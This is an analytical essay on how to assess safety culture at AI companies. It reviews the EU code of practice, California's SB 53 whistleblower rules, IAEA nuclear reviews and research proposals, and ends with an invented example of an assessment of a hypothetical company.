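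Technical reviews can still matter for culture, because they may help staff tell whether safeguards or a model's limited abilities are preventing harm. While models are too weak to do great harm, years may pass without a disaster even if the safeguards are poor. People could then credit the safeguards and rely on them when models are stronger. NASA's engineers drew a similar lesson from shuttles that returned safely despite damaged O-rings. Letting outsiders read an unredacted report, as Anthropic did, gives them a chance to catch such a mistake.

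Outsiders may soon be able to observe the culture inside AI companies more closely. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier AI companies give independent evaluators continuing access much like that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Evaluators could then attend a meeting where someone objects to a launch, and check months later what happened to that person. Staff might be more guarded at first, but most people would find that hard to keep up for a year. The evaluators would also need permission to publish what they saw, which the non-disclosure agreements at Boeing only partly allowed.

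## Rules and proposals for assessing safety culture at AI companies

AI companies that give evaluators offices will do so voluntarily and can change their minds, whereas legal rules are harder to escape. By late 2026 the European Union had a code of practice asking AI companies to promote a healthy "risk culture", and California had a law protecting some employees who report dangers. Neither provides for outsiders to assess a company's culture, as they do at nuclear plants, but several researchers have proposed this.

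### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models because of what it calls systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. In Measure 8.3 of the code, found in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories undertake to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to them.

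This demands less than the IAEA's nuclear definition, which makes safety an overriding priority. A company could accept some extra risk to release a model a month earlier and still call its approach balanced.

The code gives seven examples of signs that a risk culture is healthy. They mostly concern climate, procedure and enacted priorities.

| Sign of a healthy risk culture | What it is mainly evidence of |
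|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Espoused values |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Climate |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Enacted priorities |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Climate |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports | Enacted priorities |
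| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Procedure |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Enacted priorities |

The list includes nothing about what people take for granted. The signs are also only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could choose the easiest ones.

Other parts of the code may be more useful for studying culture. Signatories must record their key decisions about systemic risk and show these records to the EU's AI Office on request. An assessor could use them to trace past releases. Signatories must also give the people responsible for risk enough money, staff and computing power, and how they do so would reveal something about their enacted priorities. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This rule concerns structure rather than culture, but it would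 have ruled out Uber's arrangement, in which the head of operations also managed safety.

The code is voluntary. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, but companies may comply in other ways, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A company that does so has made no promise about its risk culture. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Few of them needed the safety chapter, because its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models advanced enough for these duties.

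The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal questions later that month. The questions on safety covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, but not culture (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices after recent incidents. It also describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves.

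There is still little guidance on the culture measure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets all three measures on responsibility, resources and culture. It concentrates on responsibility, on the grounds that companies most need clarification there, and provides a detailed checklist only for that measure. This choice is debatable, since a company can quickly appoint a risk officer but may never find out whether its risk culture is healthy.

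Outsiders who grade culture from published documents face the same difficulty, because their grades measure espoused values. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that 8 of 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. Yet xAI received 50 per cent on one part of the assessment for stating in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security".

### California's protection for employees

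California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. According to the copy in the online archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a danger, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law protects reports to the state's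 Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but it does not mention journalists.

The larger companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation. Directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for reports that accuse them. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

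If a dismissed employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. At NASA, by contrast, the burden of proof fell on the engineers who raised concerns.

The protection is narrow, because it covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a product engineer finds that a new model's training data included the questions from its own safety test. She probably isn't covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of SB 53. Her concern may also be too small to count as a specific and substantial danger. Most concerns that employees ordinarily raise with managers are like hers, and people's experience of raising them probably shapes the safety climate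 more than a legal right they may never use.

SB 53 therefore mainly regulates procedure. It could improve climate if employees see that people who report come to no harm, and it could eventually affect culture if companies respond well for years. One provision bears on enacted priorities, because a large company that breaks its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also lead them to make vaguer ones.

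From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised summary of employees' reports. The number of reports will be as hard to interpret as injury records, since a year without reports could mean that staff are afraid to use the channel.

### How nuclear assessors study culture

The IAEA examines nuclear plants much more closely. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency's review teams of international experts in nuclear safety. The experts visit the plant, watch staff carry out procedures, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organisation's record of past decisions. They look at matters such as training, leaders' commitment to safety, the reporting of risks, employees' understanding of those risks, and the resources available for safety.

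Combining these sources lets assessors check one against another. Suppose a plant's policy requires operators to stop work whenever they are unsure. In the survey, 90 per cent say they feel free to do so. An assessor watches a crew carry on after a gauge gives an odd reading. In interviews, nobody can remember the last time anyone stopped, and the log for the past three years contains no stoppages for unclear readings. The operators may have been unsure unusually rarely, but more likely they believe a competent person doesn't need to stop.

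Wasil and colleagues refer readers to an IAEA guide for details of the method, but that guide is about self-assessment by a plant's own organisation. Their account may therefore mix the outside reviews with these self-assessments.

The review is meant to identify improvements. The IAEA can't close a plant, because the national regulator holds legal power over it. The nuclear industry has a reasonable way to diagnose a weak culture but, as Branch and Olson found, no proven way to fix one.

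### Proposals to copy this for AI

David Manheim made an early case for applying safety culture to AI in his 2023 paper *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*. Two later papers proposed making safety culture part of formal oversight.

Wasil and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to prove that their systems are safe before developing or deploying them. A regulator would set a limit for each kind of risk, for example a chance of 1 in 100,000 that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. Companies would then present evidence that their risks were below these limits. Most of the evidence would be technical, but companies might also have to provide evidence of their safety culture or score highly enough on an independent assessment.

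Their proposal would legally require companies to prove that a model is safe, even if their managers assume it is safe until somebody proves otherwise. But nobody knows how to convert a culture score into a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the best evidence on questionnaires links group climate only modestly to everyday injuries. A good culture assessment can't make up for missing technical evidence, but a poor one could reasonably make a regulator distrust the evidence a company does provide, since people who are afraid to report bad results may have left some out.

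*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would have to include the United States and China. It would cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Government institutes would test the models, and governance audits, which accredited private firms could carry out, would check whether each developer had adequate risk management and a safety culture.

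The researchers expect governance audits to need less sensitive information than tests of models. That may be true of an audit of policies, but an assessor who traces release decisions would have to read the messages in which engineers discuss a model's most dangerous abilities. Private assessors would also need protection from pressure by their clients. BST and DNV were both paid by organisations they assessed, and an AI company could likewise choose the least demanding accredited firm. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessors and charging the company for their work.

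Under the treaty, governments would have to pause development of a model that the institutes judged unacceptably risky. Scholefield and colleagues specify no such consequence for a developer without a safety culture. They argue that audits would at least increase transparency and press companies to prioritise safety.

### The warning against installing a culture

Kroll and colleagues give a reason to be wary of all such schemes, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture like an operating system to be installed. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. It influences which actions seem possible and legitimate, such as whether a junior pilot may overrule a senior one, but it doesn't carry out those actions.

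They apply this to several popular remedies. A company may appoint an official critic, but experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent isn't genuine or the team treats it as a formality. It may require documentation, but employees may fill in forms to satisfy a rule without using them to make decisions. Permitting people to raise concerns isn't enough either, unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain kinds of concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the same argument each time.

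Their best example of such an agreement is the "error budget" used by engineers who keep large online services running. If a service promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the company delays new features. Managers can usually override this rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and they must hold a review afterwards.

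An AI company could adopt a similar rule for overdue safety tests. However, Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the error budget protects a company's own long-term interest, because the company loses customers when its service is down. Where safety conflicts with profit even in the long run, they expect that outside pressure such as regulation will be necessary.

Kroll and colleagues' warning is well founded, but it applies more to required scores than to assessments that only find out how people treat danger, which don't try to install anything. When a score is required, managers are tempted to produce it by whatever means is easiest. Kroll and colleagues also hold that techniques such as rehearsing disasters work only inside a safety culture. This is hard to test, and it leaves a company without such a culture no way to start building one. Schein's account suggests that the company could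 start by requiring the practices, since a practice that people first follow because they have to can become an assumption if they repeatedly see it succeed.

### Practical objections

Staff could rehearse or slant their answers to an assessment. At Boeing, lawyers had briefed some interviewees, and a manager whose bonus depends on the climate survey might ask the team for favourable answers. Specialists can also change the test. Kroll and colleagues recount that when a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed the danger of rising interest rates, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. Rising rates caused the bank to fail about two and a half years later.

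Assessors can respond by giving more weight to records that people made before they knew anyone would inspect them. After the first assessment, employees may write their minutes with the next one in mind. Software tools automatically record when someone changed the code, ran a test or released a model, and these logs are harder to stage than minutes. But they rarely show why people made a decision, so assessors still need the interviews.

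Critics can also object that AI researchers don't agree on the hazards, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant knows that the core must not overheat. Wasil and colleagues want regulators to set a limit for the risk that AI systems escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction, while Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on risks from hypothetical future AI. An assessor who holds either view might mistake disagreement for carelessness. It would be fairer to judge a company by how it treats the hazards named in the law and in its own framework. This would miss any hazard the company hasn't named, so assessors should also ask staff which hazards are missing.

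AI's accident record is also too short to show whether companies that do well in assessments are safer. Near misses could provide more data, but the EU code requires companies to report them only if they seem connected to a serious incident, so a regulator might never hear about a model that nearly caused serious harm. Protected reporting schemes, like those in aviation and medicine, could collect these cases. Until they do, an assessment can show how a company treats danger, but not how likely an accident is.

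Finally, AI companies can grow very fast. If a company of 600 people doubles each year and 15 per cent of its staff leave annually, it will have 2,400 people after two years. Only about 430 of them, or 18 per cent, will have been there at the start (600 × 0.85² ≈ 433). The average survey score could then change because the staff have changed, even if no individual's perceptions have. Assessors can therefore report the scores of long-serving staff and newcomers separately. Rapid growth also helps assessors, because newcomers are still learning what everyone else takes for granted and can often remember being corrected for asking the wrong question.

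### An invented assessment

A hypothetical AI company has 600 staff in 40 teams of about 15. A regulator appoints outside assessors, who use a survey, interviews and a study of past releases.

The survey has ten statements and takes five minutes, and staff answer it every March and September. The statements name the hazards and concern real conflicts, for example "my manager delays a release when a test for dangerous abilities is unfinished". The assessors report results by team, after checking that each team's members agree closely enough for an average to be meaningful. They combine teams of fewer than eight people with similar ones to protect anonymity. Small changes mean little because they can happen by chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, random variation will often move the average of a team of 15 by 0.3 points between surveys.

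The assessors then interview 40 people for an hour each, including executives, contractors, eight people who joined in the past six months and five who have left the company. They ask interviewees to describe the last time somebody brought bad news and what happened next.

The company made 30 releases in the past two years, and the assessors study 12 of them. They take the six that were furthest behind schedule, because the schedule is most likely to conflict with safety there, and choose six of the others at random. For each release, they record which tests the team planned and which it finished, who objected, what managers asked for in reply, and whether promised follow-up work took place. They also check what happened to the objector at the next pay review. One assessor reads only documents from before the release date, to avoid judging a decision by its outcome.

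The survey results are good, with a company average of 4.1 out of 5 and only two teams below 3.2. The records are more worrying. Staff raised serious objections to eight of the 12 releases, and in seven cases managers asked the objector to demonstrate that the model would cause harm. Teams postponed nine tests until after release and later ran only two of them. In the interviews, several newcomers say they have learned not to raise a concern unless they can demonstrate the harm.

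If managers had been equally likely to ask for proof of harm or proof of safety, they would have asked for proof of harm at least seven times out of eight only about 3.5 per cent of the time (9/256). The pattern is therefore probably not due to chance, but the objections may have been weak, so the assessors ask two engineers from elsewhere to judge them without knowing the outcomes. The engineers think six of the eight objections justified a test before release.

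The assessors conclude that people at the company assume a model is ready unless someone can show it is dangerous. They predict in writing that managers will ask for proof of harm at the next late release, and arrange to check the prediction. Twelve decisions are enough to reveal a common habit but not a rare one. If managers ignored a serious warning in one release out of ten, there would be a 28 per cent chance that none of the 12 decisions showed it (0.9^12).

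### What leaders should do with the result

This company has a good climate and an unsound assumption. Other companies might have any of the four combinations in the table, and many would fall somewhere between them.

| Result | In the first month | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Good climate, sound assumptions | Tell all staff about a release that an objection rightly delayed; visit the lowest-scoring teams | Rehearse failures; trace decisions again after rapid growth or a change of leaders |
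| Good climate, unsound assumptions | Show staff the traced decisions; run the overdue tests; require written evidence of safety before the next release | Agree limits in advance and keep to them; promote people who find serious faults; trace new decisions each year |
| Bad climate, sound assumptions | Explain recent decisions; answer every open concern; stop managers from investigating reports about their own teams | Give supervisors regular feedback from their teams; examine the records again if scores stay low |
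| Bad climate, unsound assumptions | Postpone the riskiest release; send serious concerns straight to the directors; protect the people who raised them | Change budgets, bonuses and some of the people who approve releases; have different assessors repeat the work |

If a company has a good safety climate and sound assumptions, its leaders should be pleased but not relax, since the company may not yet have faced a really expensive choice. They can prepare for one by imagining that the next model has caused a disaster and asking each team to explain how. Kroll and colleagues note that this exercise, a premortem, lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Growth may be the greatest threat. If the company hires 600 people in a year, there will be as many newcomers as people who can teach them why the precautions exist.

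A good climate with unsound assumptions is the most deceptive combination, because leaders see good survey results and have no reason to look further. Another campaign to encourage people to speak up would do little at the invented company, where staff already raise objections and managers overrule them. Its leaders should change what counts as an adequate answer to an objection. For example, they might agree not to release any model with more than two overdue tests unless the chief executive approves an exception in writing, with reasons that all staff can read.

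Once staff have seen how the company handled past objections, the average safety climate score may fall, for example from 4.1 to 3.7, before it improves. Leaders who treat the fall as a failure will teach managers to hide the next set of records. A better test of safety culture is how the company acts when a release is late and a competitor has just launched a stronger model.

If the climate is bad but the assumptions are sound, staff may not know how carefully managers decide. Perhaps the company dismissed a researcher for reasons it couldn't explain, or one supervisor shouts at people. These problems are easier to fix, and the trials with factory supervisors suggest scores could improve within months. They are still urgent, because careful managers can't act on a fault that nobody dares to mention. If scores remain low after a year, the assessors should consider whether they misjudged the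 assumptions, because staff may know about unrecorded decisions.

Where safety culture and safety climate are both bad, the survey answers are probably accurate, and leaders should not try to raise the scores directly. Staff who distrust their managers for good reason would be taking a risk if a friendly campaign persuaded them to speak up. The directors may have to act themselves, because the executives who would normally lead the reform made the decisions that the assessors criticised. The directors could keep experienced engineers who share the old assumption but give someone else the power to approve releases.
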